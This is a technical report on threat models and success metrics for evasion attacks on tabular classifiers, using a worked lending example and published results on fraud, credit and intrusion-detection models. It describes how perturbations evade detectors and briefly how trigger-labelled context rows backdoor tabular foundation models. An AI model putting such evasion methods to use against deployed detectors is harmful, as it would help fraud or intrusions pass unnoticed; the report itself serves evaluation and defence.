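# Threat models for evasion attacks on tabular classifiers when the attacker knows the training data

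## Tabular classifiers, evasion attacks and threat models

A tabular classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a label to a row of a table. Banks use such models to score loan applications and flag fraudulent payments, hospitals use them to support diagnosis, and network operators use them to detect malicious traffic. An evasion attack changes the row at prediction time, without altering the trained model, so that the model gives a wrong label. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning via a Systematic Literature Review* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fraudulent payment that a detector would pass as legitimate if its amount changed from 100 to 101 euros.

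A threat model states what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and how far the attacker may change a row. A claim that a classifier withstands evasion holds only relative to a threat model. The attacker in this report has read the training rows and labels but cannot alter them, and must keep each modified input row within a stated distance of the original.

### What the model takes in and puts out

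Each row of a training table is one case (an applicant, a payment, a network connection), each column is one feature, and each row has a known label. *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) represents a row as a vector x with d entries and its label y as one of C classes. Training means choosing a function f that maps the rows to their labels with little total error, usually with a penalty on complicated functions. Some columns are numeric, such as income, and others are categorical, such as marital status, where the values have no order. Ordinal columns, such as level of schooling, have ordered values but no fixed distance between levels.

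Many models work badly when numeric columns have very different ranges, so developers usually rescale the columns first. Min-max scaling replaces a value v by (v − min)/(max − min), which sends the smallest value in the column to 0 and the largest to 1. Standardisation replaces it by (v − mean)/(standard deviation), so that one unit is one standard deviation. The choice affects how far an attack with a distance limit can change a value. If incomes in a table run from 0 to 200,000 euros with a standard deviation of 30,000, a step of 0.1 is 20,000 euros under min-max scaling and 3,000 under standardisation. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses min-max scaling and *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) uses standardisation, so a limit of 0.1 means different things in the two papers.

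Categories need a numerical form too. One-hot encoding replaces a categorical column with one column per value, with a single 1 and the rest 0. If the values are single, married and divorced, a married applicant becomes [0, 1, 0]. This can add many columns. Adult, a widely used table of US census records, has 6 numeric and 8 categorical columns, but the encoded version in *TabAttackBench* has 105, of which 99 represent categories. Numbering the values instead keeps a single column. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that one-hot encoding can erase the order of an ordinal column, while integer codes can impose an order on categories that have none. For example, integer codes might put married one unit from single and widowed three units away, so an attacker's change to widowed would measure as three times larger only because of how the values were numbered.

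Model families differ in how much of this preparation they need. The three in wide use are boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees, with XGBoost the best-known implementation), neural networks, and tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which are pretrained and take labelled rows as part of their input at prediction time. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared the families over 3,030 datasets and found no dominant winner, though TabPFN's size limits meant it could be run on only 1,815 of them. A robustness claim may therefore concern any of the three. In *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical tables, the boosted trees skip the standard preprocessing and the foundation models generally rely on their own internal normalisation. An analyst can still measure distances in scaled units for such models, but the models may never receive the scaled values.

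Data preparation can also hide a change from the model entirely. The *OmniTabBench* pipeline clips most numeric columns to the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles before any model receives them. If income is one of these columns, doubling an income already above the 95th percentile doesn't change the model's input.

The classifier computes a score for each class and assigns the label of the class with the largest score. In a linear classifier, the scores are Wᵀx + b, where W contains one weight for each pair of feature and class, and b contains one constant per class. A typical neural network applies the same last step to a learned transformation of x. For example, suppose a loan model gives an applicant scores of 2.1 for "low risk", 1.7 for "medium" and −0.4 for "high". The label is "low risk", and a change to the row that closes the 0.4 gap between "low risk" and "medium" is enough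 to alter it. With two classes, the model can compute a single score g(x), and the label depends on which side of a threshold it falls.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes poisoning, evasion and backdoor attacks by which data the attacker can change. In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or modifies training rows, and the model learns something wrong from them. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data unchanged and modifies the row that the deployed model has to classify. A backdoor attack usually requires changing both the training data and the row to be classified. The attacker plants a pattern, called the trigger, in some training rows and later adds the same trigger to a row at prediction time to cause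 the error. Older papers use other terms. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2016), for example, calls poisoning "causative" and evasion "exploratory".

An attacker who can read the training data but not change it falls on the evasion side of this division, because the attacker gains knowledge without altering the model. Vassilev and colleagues note that access to data, code or parameters can be crucial to stronger attacks even when the attacker cannot modify any of them. An attacker who can change the training data has a different power, and a defence against one kind of attacker need not help against the other. Some threat models explicitly rule out this power. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) assumes "No Training Control", meaning that the attacker has no influence over the training data, the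 training procedure or the selection of features.

The boundary between evasion and poisoning is harder to see in tabular foundation models, because they receive the labelled rows as context at prediction time, so an attack at that point could be either. Nassiri and colleagues call an attack evasion if the attacker controls only the row to be classified, and poisoning if the attacker tampers with the labelled context. Their results suggest that the distinction is worth keeping. On CIC-IDS2017, a network traffic dataset, they put a trigger and a false "benign" label on 10 of 2,000 context rows. On average over five trials, TabPFN-2.5 then classified 95.9% of malicious rows with the trigger as benign, and TabICL, another foundation model, 99.7%.

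They also tested a much weaker kind of influence, in which the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context. Filling up to a fifth of the context with rows close to the opposite class caused no systematic loss of accuracy. Choosing rows is still a form of control over the context, which an attacker with training-data access in the sense used here can only read.

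### Goal, knowledge and capability

The usual format for an evasion threat model comes from *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013). The paper showed how to attack support vector machines and neural networks by following the gradient of the classifier's score, and tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files. It describes the attacker under three headings.

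The goal in their setting is for a malicious sample to pass as legitimate. Pushing the score g(x) just below the threshold would be enough, but a defender could undo that attack by moving the threshold slightly. So they have the attacker make g(x) as small as possible, to cause a confident mistake. An attacker's goal can therefore include the margin by which the classifier is wrong, as well as the label it assigns.

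Under knowledge they list what an attacker may have:

- the training set or part of it;
- the feature representation, that is, how a real object becomes a row of numbers;
- the type of learning algorithm and the form of its decision function;
- the trained model itself, for example the weights of a linear classifier;
- feedback from the classifier, such as its labels for samples of the attacker's choosing.

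An attacker can have some of this knowledge without the rest. Biggio and colleagues test two scenarios. Their perfect-knowledge attacker knows the feature space, the type of classifier and the trained model. Their limited-knowledge attacker knows the feature space and the type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data, so must collect a separate sample from the same source, for instance by recording network traffic, and train a substitute on it. An attacker who has the developer's exact training data but not the trained model falls between these two scenarios.

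The later terms white-box, grey-box and black-box do not fully close this gap. Vassilev and colleagues count the training data as part of white-box knowledge, while Dyrmishi and colleagues give access to the training dataset as one example of a grey-box attack. The label alone therefore doesn't establish whether the attacker has the data, the parameters or both, so a careful claim lists what the attacker has.

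Capability covers what the attacker may change. In evasion this is only the test data, and Biggio and colleagues explicitly rule out altering the training data. The attacker may be able to edit the feature vector directly or only the object it represents, and may or may not be able to change one feature without affecting others. Biggio and colleagues observe that removing content from a PDF file is not feasible, and that adding content can change several features at once. They limit the amount of change with d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max, where x⁰ is the original sample and d is a distance that should reflect the attacker's effort. A larger d_max simulates a stronger attacker. In spam filtering, d might count the words changed.

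### Why tables differ from images

Much of the research on evasion developed around images, where a distance limit is simple to justify. Every pixel is a number on the same scale, and if all of them change only slightly, a person still sees the same thing in the picture. Most of these conditions don't hold for tables.

The columns of a table have different units. A year of age and a euro of income have no natural common measure, but scaling the columns sets one, even if nobody intended it. If ages in a table run from 20 to 70 and incomes from 0 to 200,000 euros, min-max scaling makes a difference of one year equal to a difference of 4,000 euros.

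A categorical feature can't change by a small amount. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) illustrates this with the switch from [0, 1, 0] to [1, 0, 0], a large jump of fixed size. The straight-line distance between these points is √2 (about 1.41), whereas a step of 1 covers the entire observed range of a min-max scaled numeric column. A distance limit of 1.2 would therefore prevent the attacker from changing any category but still allow them to move an applicant from the lowest income to the highest. Intermediate points such as [0.1, 0.9, 0] are close to the original, but no applicant could have those values.

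Columns also depend on one another. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a table in which total debt is the sum of mortgage debt and credit-card debt. If an attacker lowers the total without adjusting the parts, the record becomes inconsistent, and a routine data check would catch it. The attacker may be unable to change other columns, such as date of birth, at all. Such rules are called feasibility constraints.

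The most awkward difference from images is that a small change to a row can change its true label. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one column, but a bank that then declines the loan has made no error, since the applicant really is a worse risk. A changed row is evidence against the model only if the original label still holds. People can usually check this for an image by looking at it, but for a table they have to argue it from domain knowledge. Where that argument fails, a high attack success rate may include correct predictions.

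### The threat model in one formula

Let x be the original row, y its true label, f the classifier and δ the perturbation, meaning the difference between the changed row and the original. The attacker's problem is then:

**using K, find δ such that f(x + δ) ∈ G, d(x, x + δ) ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ V**

Here K is what the attacker knows, and it includes all or part of the training data. The formula has five open slots:

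| Slot | What a claim has to state |
|---|---|
| G, the goal | any label other than y (an untargeted attack), or one label chosen in advance (a targeted attack) |
| K, the knowledge | how much of the training data, and whether also the model's parameters or its answers to queries |
| d, the distance | how to add up changes across columns, and in which scaling |
| ε, the size | the largest distance allowed |
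| V, the valid rows | which columns may change, and which rules the changed row must obey |

Published experiments assume quite different threat models. He and colleagues run untargeted attacks with full access to the dataset and the model, using perturbation sizes from 0.01 to 1 on min-max-scaled columns. Nassiri and colleagues give their evasion attacker the model's output probabilities but not its parameters or gradients. They let the attacker change any column, but limit the largest change in a single column to between 0.05 and 0.5 standard deviations. Because of these differences, a success rate from one experiment is weak evidence about the other.

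Knowledge, K, also differs from the other four slots. Once G, d, ε and V are fixed, K does not affect whether a harmful row exists near x, only the attacker's chance of finding one. A proof that no such row exists therefore holds against every attacker who keeps to the limits, including one who has the whole training set. A failed attack supports a weaker claim, because an attacker who knew more or searched better might have succeeded.

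## Untargeted attacks within a distance budget

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any label other than the right one. In the notation of the general formula, with ε as the distance budget, the attacker needs a perturbation δ such that:

**f(x + δ) ≠ y and d(x, x + δ) ≤ ε**

Any feasibility constraints apply in addition to the distance budget. In He and colleagues' example of a credit model, the attacker starts from a "low-risk" borrower and succeeds if the model's answer changes to either "medium" or "high-risk". Most research on tabular data assumes this goal. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 61 attacks, of which 38 are only untargeted, 14 are only targeted and 9 work either way. They suggest that the untargeted case is easier to study, and that causing some failure is the least an attacker would want. Most of the attacks also handle only two classes, where there is just one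 wrong label, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

### A worked example

Suppose a lender's model uses two columns, income (x₁) and savings (x₂), both min-max scaled to [0, 1]. It can decline an application, refer it to a human underwriter or approve it, and it computes these scores:

- decline: 0
- refer: 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3.7
- approve: 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 8.4

For an applicant at x = (0.4, 0.5), the scores are 0, −0.5 and −2.0, so the model predicts "decline". We assume for now that this is also the true label.

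Let d be the straight-line (L2) distance, √(δ₁² + δ₂²). A perturbation δ raises the "refer" score by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, and "refer" overtakes "decline" once this rise exceeds 0.5. For a given length, the rise is largest when δ points in the direction (3, 4), where it equals 5 times the length because √(3² + 4²) = 5. The perturbation must therefore be longer than 0.5/5 = 0.1. At exactly 0.1 in this direction, the row is (0.46, 0.58) and the two scores tie at 0. Any further step in the same direction changes the label to "refer". The "approve" region is further away, so the untargeted distance is 0.1.

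If incomes run from 0 to 200,000 euros and savings from 0 to 50,000, this change adds 12,000 euros to income and 4,000 to savings.

The same calculation works for any flat boundary wᵀx + b = 0, whose distance from x is |wᵀx + b| divided by the length of w. DeepFool, one of the attacks He and colleagues benchmark, is based on this calculation. Neural networks and boosted trees have curved or stepped boundaries, so an attacker usually has to search for the nearest point with a wrong label instead of computing it directly.

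### Two readings of a flipped label

Papers often describe an evasion attack as one that "flips the label", which can mean two things. Under the true-label reading, the attack succeeds if the model's prediction on the perturbed input differs from the true label, f(x + δ) ≠ y. Under the prediction-change reading, it succeeds if that prediction differs from the model's prediction on the original input, f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

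When the model classifies the original row correctly, f(x) = y and the two conditions are identical. They differ when the model already gets the row wrong. If the same applicant's true label is "refer", the model's decision to decline is a mistake even before any attack, so the attack has already succeeded with δ = 0 under the true-label reading. Under the prediction-change reading, the attacker still has to move the row by 0.1 to succeed, which changes the model's output to "refer", the correct label.

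The prediction-change reading is practical because a tester can apply it to rows whose true labels are unknown, but it can also reward useless models. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that a network that always makes the same incorrect prediction satisfies it perfectly. For example, a lender's model that declines every applicant would be perfectly robust in this sense at every budget.

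Both readings occur in work on tabular data. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) defines success against the true label and skips rows the model already misclassifies, so the two readings agree on the rows it attacks. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) defines the attacker's goal as a change of prediction but computes robust accuracy against the true label. The formula and the metric agree only on rows the model classified correctly before the attack.

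On LCLD, a credit-scoring table, the five neural networks that Simonetto and colleagues tested had accuracies between 66.4% and 69.5% before any attack, so what counts as a success would have depended on the choice between the two readings for about a third of the rows.

### The premise that the true label stays the same

Even the true-label reading compares the model's prediction for the changed row with y, the original row's true label, which assumes that y is still correct for the changed row. This assumption fails for a switch from "employed" to "unemployed", an example from Dyrmishi and colleagues, if the applicant really has lost the job.

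The effect on the true label depends on whether the applicant's employment changed or only the record of it did. If the applicant still has the job and somebody has falsely entered "unemployed", the applicant's ability to repay hasn't changed, and declining the application is a mistake. The more likely fraud is an unemployed applicant claiming to be employed. The true label stays the same in that case too, because the claim doesn't make repayment more likely.

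Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, give formal definitions that separate these cases. Let c(x) be the true label of x, and let x′ be any row within the budget. They distinguish three conditions under which x′ counts as a successful attack:

- prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x)
- corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x)
- error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′)

The corrupted-instance condition is the true-label reading. It assumes the classifier should recover the original row's label from a corrupted copy, which suits a false entry in an application form. The error-region condition compares the model's prediction with the new row's true label, so it suits an applicant whose circumstances have really changed.

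For each condition, Diochnos and colleagues define risk as the probability that a randomly drawn row has a successful x′ within distance r. At r = 0, the error-region and corrupted-instance risks both equal the model's ordinary error rate, while the prediction-change risk is 0. The error-region and corrupted-instance conditions coincide if nearby rows share a true label, an assumption they call "truth proximity". The prediction-change condition coincides with them only if the model is also right on the original rows.

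The lending example shows how far the definitions can diverge. Suppose that the true boundary between "decline" and "refer" runs parallel to the model's boundary but not necessarily in the same place. The distance at which an attack on the applicant first succeeds is then as follows:

| Situation | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label "decline", true boundary 0.15 away | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
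| True label "decline", true boundary 0.05 away | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| True label "decline", model right on every possible row | 0.1 | 0.1 | no successful row exists |
| True label "refer", model already wrong | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The usual formula gives the right answer when the true boundary is 0.15 away. But it reports a successful attack just beyond 0.1 even when the model is right everywhere. This is partly why Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition.

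They also show that the usual definitions can overstate robustness. Suppose rows consist of yes/no columns, every combination is equally likely, and distance is the number of columns changed. The correct answer is "yes" whenever 2 particular columns are both "yes", but the model has learned to answer "yes" only when 20 columns, including those 2, are all "yes". Their formula for the average distance to a prediction change is |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|), where |h| is the number of columns in the model's rule, so an attacker needs about 10 changes on average. Their upper bound on the average distance to the error region, the set of rows the model gets wrong, is one more than the number of columns in the shorter rule, or 3 changes here. The model looks robust under prediction change because it nearly always answers "no", including on rows where the answer should be "yes".

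A tester seldom knows c(x′). Wang and colleagues note that the error-region condition usually cannot be measured because perturbed points have no labels, so they use the corrupted-instance condition instead. This choice is reasonable, but it requires a budget small enough that the perturbation does not change the true label.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when a change within the budget alters the correct label. They used a classifier of handwritten digits with a formal guarantee that, for 87% of the test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move the prediction away from the original label. They then altered digits within that limit until people read them as different digits. The classifier's predictions matched the human labels for 60% of the images altered by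 an algorithm and only 12% of those altered by hand. It was wrong because its prediction stayed the same when the correct label changed. The same error appears in the second row of the table, where an applicant who moves by 0.08 should be referred but the model still declines.

They call the size of the smallest change to a row x that alters its true class ε\*(x). A budget below ε\*(x) therefore can't change the row's true class. In the second row of the table, ε\*(x) is 0.05. They also prove that constructing a distance under which rows of the same class are always closer than rows of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, so finding a better distance is not an easy solution.

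Anyone who can read the training table, including the attacker, can partly check whether a classifier could be correct throughout the budget around every row. If two rows with different labels lie within 2ε of each other, no classifier can be, because the point halfway between them would need both labels. This is seldom a problem for images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that removing three of the 73,257 examples in SVHN, a collection of house-number images, leaves the closest pair with different labels 0.094 apart in their most different pixel, which is more than twice the usual budget of 0.031.

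Tables vary more. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) scaled every column of 13 tables to [0, 1] and calculated how many rows would have to be removed from each so that no two nearly identical rows had different labels. Eight tables needed no removals, and the other five could keep 97%, 88%, 83%, 79% and 68% of their rows.

The lowest figure is for compasbin, a table in which every column is binary. Rows that are close enough to count as nearly identical in such a table are fully identical, and some have different labels, so no classifier can be right on more than 68% of them. The labels differ because the columns leave out something that affects the outcome, which means a row has no single true label to preserve. The figure is therefore not evidence that small changes alter the true label.

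Among the eight tables that needed no removals, the closest pair with different labels was 0.11 apart in diabetes, a medical table, and 0.000063 apart in spambase, a table of e-mails. We can't tell from one close pair how many rows have such neighbours. Still, using a budget of 0.1 on these tables requires a justification that using 0.031 on SVHN does not.

Few studies provide that argument. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 6 of the 53 studies they reviewed explicitly considered whether a change preserves the row's meaning. Some of the six avoid changing the columns most closely tied to the class. Another restricts each column to the values observed in rows of the same class, which an attacker with the training data can compute. This rule is sensible, but it checks each column separately, so it cannot exclude combinations of values that would change the true label.

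Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, reject the requirement that the true class stay the same. They argue that an attack is a valid threat if it reaches the attacker's goal with a feasible row and within budget. This is convincing for fraud detection, where a payment made with a stolen card remains fraudulent whatever amount or device the record shows. It is less convincing for lending. If applicants get approved by actually earning and saving more, the lender may have lost nothing, and counting their approval as a failure would make the model look worse than it is.

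### Fixed budget and minimum distance

There are two ways to pose the attacker's problem. The fixed-budget form sets ε in advance and asks whether any perturbation within it succeeds. The minimum-distance form sets no limit and asks how small a successful perturbation can be:

**ρ(x) = inf { d(x, x + δ) : f(x + δ) ≠ y }**

Here inf denotes the greatest lower bound, which is needed because a smallest successful perturbation may not exist. In the lending example, every length above 0.1 suffices, but at exactly 0.1 the outcome depends on how the model breaks ties. According to Kireev and colleagues, researchers studying evasion first looked for attacks of minimal cost and later largely moved to fixed budgets.

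Each form can be derived from the other. If ρ(x) < ε, some successful perturbation is shorter than ε, so the fixed-budget attack succeeds. If ρ(x) > ε, every successful perturbation is longer than ε, so the attack fails. If ρ(x) = ε, the attack succeeds exactly when some successful perturbation has length ε.

A perturbation that succeeds at one budget is also allowed at every larger one, so as ε grows, attacks start to succeed at a single threshold, ρ(x). A tester who could determine exactly whether an attack can succeed at any given budget could find ρ(x) by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. If the attack fails at 0.05 and succeeds at 0.15, the next budget to try is 0.1.

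A successful perturbation of length 0.13 proves that ρ(x) is at most 0.13, but a failed search gives no bound on ρ(x). Many fixed-budget attacks maximise the model's loss, a smooth measure of how badly it does on y, because the predicted label changes in jumps. Raising the loss doesn't always change the label, however. Moving the applicant by 0.09 towards "refer" brings the scores closer together and so raises the loss, but the model still declines.

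The minimum distances ρ for the rows of a table determine how many rows withstand the attack at any budget. Suppose three rows have ρ = 0, 0.1 and 0.3, where the model already misclassifies the row with ρ = 0. Two rows withstand the attack at a budget of 0.05, one does at 0.2, and none do beyond 0.3. The average of ρ is 0.4/3, or about 0.133, which is also the area under the curve that plots the fraction of rows that withstand the attack against the budget (0.1 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3). A result at one fixed budget is a single point on this curve, so two models with the same result at that budget may differ widely at others.

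If no change of any size can make the model mislabel a particular row, ρ is infinite for that row, and so is the average. For example, the model that declines everybody has an infinite average if even one applicant deserves to be declined. Using the median or the curve avoids this problem.

### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Two numbers summarise an attack at a fixed budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacked rows on which the attacker reaches the goal, and robust accuracy is the share of rows that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Whether the two add up to 1, as readers often assume, depends on which rows each number covers.

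Dyrmishi and colleagues define both as fractions of the adversarial examples generated. When they are defined this way and success is measured against the true label, the two always sum to one, because the model either classifies a changed row correctly or doesn't. Dyrmishi and colleagues also state that the two sum to one if and only if the attacker starts solely from correctly classified rows. That condition matters when the denominators differ, as they often do.

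Let A be the model's accuracy before the attack, and suppose that the attacker tries only the rows it classifies correctly and succeeds on a share s of them. The success rate is s. Robust accuracy over all rows is A(1 − s), because the rows that were wrong at the start stay wrong. The sum falls short of one by:

**1 − [s + A(1 − s)] = (1 − A)(1 − s)**

This is zero only if the model was right on every row or the attack succeeded on every row it tried.

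Simonetto and colleagues' results on LCLD show how much an attack's success rate can be inflated by counting rows that the model already misclassified. One of their attacks reduced the accuracy of STG, a neural network that learns which columns to use, from 66.4% to 55.5%. The attack therefore changed the outcome on 10.9% of all rows, or 16.4% of those that STG had classified correctly. Subtracting robust accuracy from one gives 44.5%, because it also counts the rows that STG had misclassified before the attack. For another network, RLN, accuracy fell from 68.3% to 0.2%, and the two calculations almost agree, at 99.7% and 99.8%.

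If any change in prediction counts as a success, the success rate and robust accuracy can add up to more than 100%. Suppose a two-class model is right on 70 of 100 rows, and an attack flips its predictions on 50 of those and 20 of the other 30. The success rate is 70%, and robust accuracy is 40% because 20 correct predictions did not change and the attack corrected another 20.

Simonetto and colleagues attack only rows from the class an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses or rejected loans, and Djilani and colleagues compute robust accuracy over the positive class alone. Their robust accuracy is therefore a recall, the share of one class that the model still catches, and does not measure errors on the other class. Simonetto and colleagues also count a row as correctly classified if the attack produces an invalid record, so an attack that often breaks the validity rules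 makes the model look more robust.

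## Targeted attacks towards a chosen label

A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. If t is that label, the attacker needs a perturbation δ such that:

**f(x + δ) = t and d(x, x + δ) ≤ ε**

*Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) defines the goal in nearly the same way for image classifiers and argues that it is more realistic than the untargeted goal. This is often true for tabular classifiers too. For example, someone hiding malicious network traffic wants the detector to label it "benign" and gains nothing if the detector mistakes one kind of attack for another.

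### Neighbouring goals and other uses of the word

He and colleagues distinguish four goals an attacker can have. Applied to the lender in the worked example, they are:

| Goal | What counts as success | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence reduction | the model is less certain, but its label stays the same | "decline", with a lower probability |
| Nontargeted misclassification | any wrong label | a declined applicant gets "refer" or "approve" |
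| Targeted misclassification | the chosen label, whatever class the row came from | any applicant gets "approve" |
| Source/target misclassification | the chosen label, for rows of one stated class | a declined applicant gets "approve" |

Confidence reduction can matter even though it changes no label. The applicant in the worked example has scores of 0 for "decline", −0.5 for "refer" and −2.0 for "approve". The commonly used softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, converts these to probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%. Moving the applicant by 0.09 towards "refer" lowers the probability of "decline" to 44%. The model still declines the applicant, but a lender that sends its less certain decisions to a human might now send this one.

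Targeted and source/target attacks have the same success condition for a single row, but their success rates cover different sets of rows. A rate for "any applicant to approve" combines declined applicants with referred ones, who usually need smaller changes to be approved, so the rate depends on how many of each the table contains.

The word "targeted" has other meanings in this literature. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, uses it for an attack on one chosen row. The attacker puts copies of that row with a false label into the model's context, which is poisoning, not evasion. Djilani and colleagues call their evasion attacks "targeted test-time attacks", although their formal goal is any change of label. In work on transfer attacks, the "target model" is the model under attack. A claim about targeted robustness should therefore name the label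 t.

### The untargeted distance is the smallest targeted distance

The minimum distance for a particular target t is:

**ρₜ(x) = inf { d(x, x + δ) : f(x + δ) = t }**

If the model never gives the label t, this distance is infinite. The untargeted distance ρ(x) from the previous section is related to the targeted ones by:

**ρ(x) = min over all t ≠ y of ρₜ(x)**

The model gives each row exactly one label, so a perturbation succeeds in an untargeted attack exactly when it succeeds for at least one of the C − 1 classes other than y. The formula follows because the greatest lower bound of the distances in a finite union of sets is the smallest of the greatest lower bounds for the individual sets. The proof works for any distance d and any set of valid rows V, provided that both stay the same for every goal.

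A targeted attack that succeeds within ε is also a successful untargeted attack within ε, so a proof that no untargeted attack can succeed on a row within ε rules out every target. A proof for one target does not rule out the others. Among rows of one class, the true untargeted success rate is at least the rate for any single target and at most the sum of the rates for all targets.

In the lending example, the distance is 0.3 to "approve" and 0.1 to "refer", and the smaller of the two is the untargeted distance. "Approve" has to outscore both "decline" and "refer". Its score rises by up to 10 per unit of distance and the "refer" score by up to 5, both fastest in the direction (3, 4). "Approve" starts 2.0 behind "decline", so it catches up after 2.0/10 = 0.2. It starts 1.5 behind "refer" and gains on it by only 5 per unit, so it needs 1.5/5 = 0.3. At that distance, the row is (0.58, 0.74)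 and "approve" and "refer" tie at 1.0.

With a budget of ε = 0.2, the untargeted attack succeeds because the attacker can reach "refer", but the attack aimed at "approve" fails. Reaching "approve" requires a little more than 36,000 euros of extra income and 12,000 euros of extra savings, three times the increases needed for "refer".

A targeted attack is never easier than an untargeted one, and for at least one target it is equally hard. Sehwag and colleagues call targeted attacks "strictly harder", which is true here of "approve" but not of "refer", which is as hard as the untargeted goal. The choice of target therefore affects any reported average. For this applicant, an evaluator could report a distance of 0.1 for the nearest target, 0.3 for the furthest, or 0.2 for a target picked at random.

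The larger distance also makes it less safe to assume that the true label stays the same, so an evaluation with a budget large enough to test distant targets needs a stronger argument that t is still wrong for the changed row.

### Two loss functions

Targeted and untargeted attacks that use gradients differ in which loss they try to change. Let J(x, c) be the model's loss on x if c were the right class. A common choice is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to c. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, set out both goals for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every column by ε in a single step:

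- untargeted: x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))
- targeted: x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t))

Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each column. The sign function keeps only whether that rate is positive or negative. The untargeted step raises the loss on the true label without specifying which label should replace it, while the targeted step lowers the loss on the chosen label.

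The untargeted and targeted losses can lead an attacker to different labels. Suppose an attacker moves the applicant in the direction (3, 4). The untargeted loss keeps rising, so an attacker who maximizes it with a budget of 0.4 passes through the "refer" region and ends in "approve". The loss for the target "refer" falls until the distance is 0.2, halfway across that region, and then rises as "approve" becomes more likely. An attacker who wants "refer" should therefore stop at 0.2, or at least before 0.3, where the region ends.

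A falling targeted loss doesn't guarantee success, and neither does a rising untargeted loss. At a distance of 0.2, the probability of "approve" has risen from 8% to 27%, but the model refers the application because "refer" has a probability of 45%.

### Why measured results can break the order

The minimum formula describes the best possible attacks, but a real search can miss them. Sah and Ghasemzadeh's FGSM results are a clear example, although the inputs were raw accelerometer recordings rather than table rows. With full access to the network under attack, untargeted FGSM succeeded on 74.1% of inputs at ε = 0.1 and 89.7% at ε = 0.9. The success rate of targeted FGSM fell from 8.6% to 0.55% over the same range.

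The best possible success rate can't fall as the budget grows, so this fall comes from the attack, probably because one full-size step can overshoot the region of the chosen class. For the same target, the success rate of the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small steps, rose from 64.8% to nearly 100%.

Targeted attacks did better than untargeted ones in a case study on tabular data. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a robustness-testing tool, AURORA, and applies it to CatBoost, a boosted-tree model. The model was trained to detect network intrusions by classifying traffic as benign (class 0) or as one of three classes of attack. It was 99.3% accurate on the 1,000 test rows used. The untargeted runs tried to change the label of every row. The targeted runs aimed for class 0 and skipped the 263 rows the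 model already assigned to it, leaving 737.

They report the untargeted result as the share of all 1,000 predictions that changed, and the targeted result as the share of the 737 attacked rows that reached class 0. Converting both to counts makes them easier to compare:

| Attack | Untargeted: label changed, of 1,000 | Targeted: reached class 0, of 737 | Targeted: any label change, of 737 |
|---|---|---|---|
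| A2PM | 892 | 623 (84.5%) | 721 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, constrained | 429 | 356 (48.3%) | 414 |
| BoundaryAttack, constrained | 94 | 90 (12.2%) | 109 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, unconstrained | 818 | 737 (100%) | 737 |
| BoundaryAttack, unconstrained | 688 | 737 (100%) | 737 |

A2PM was designed for tables, while the other two attacks come from image research. The constrained versions round the result to a valid record after the search ends. The unconstrained versions produced such unrealistic rows that AURORA's distance adjustment cut their 100% targeted success rates to 0.14%. A fourth attack, ZOO, changed no labels in any run.

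The targeted and untargeted success rates for constrained HopSkipJumpAttack can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. The targeted run reached class 0 on 356 of the 737 non-benign rows (48.3%), while the untargeted run changed the predicted class on 429 of all 1,000 rows (42.9%). The published figures don't include how many of those 429 rows were non-benign, so we can't tell which run succeeded more often on the same rows. For A2PM, the untargeted run did. It changed the prediction on 892 rows, of which at most 263 were benign, so at least 629 were non-benign, compared with the 623 that reached class 0 in the targeted run.

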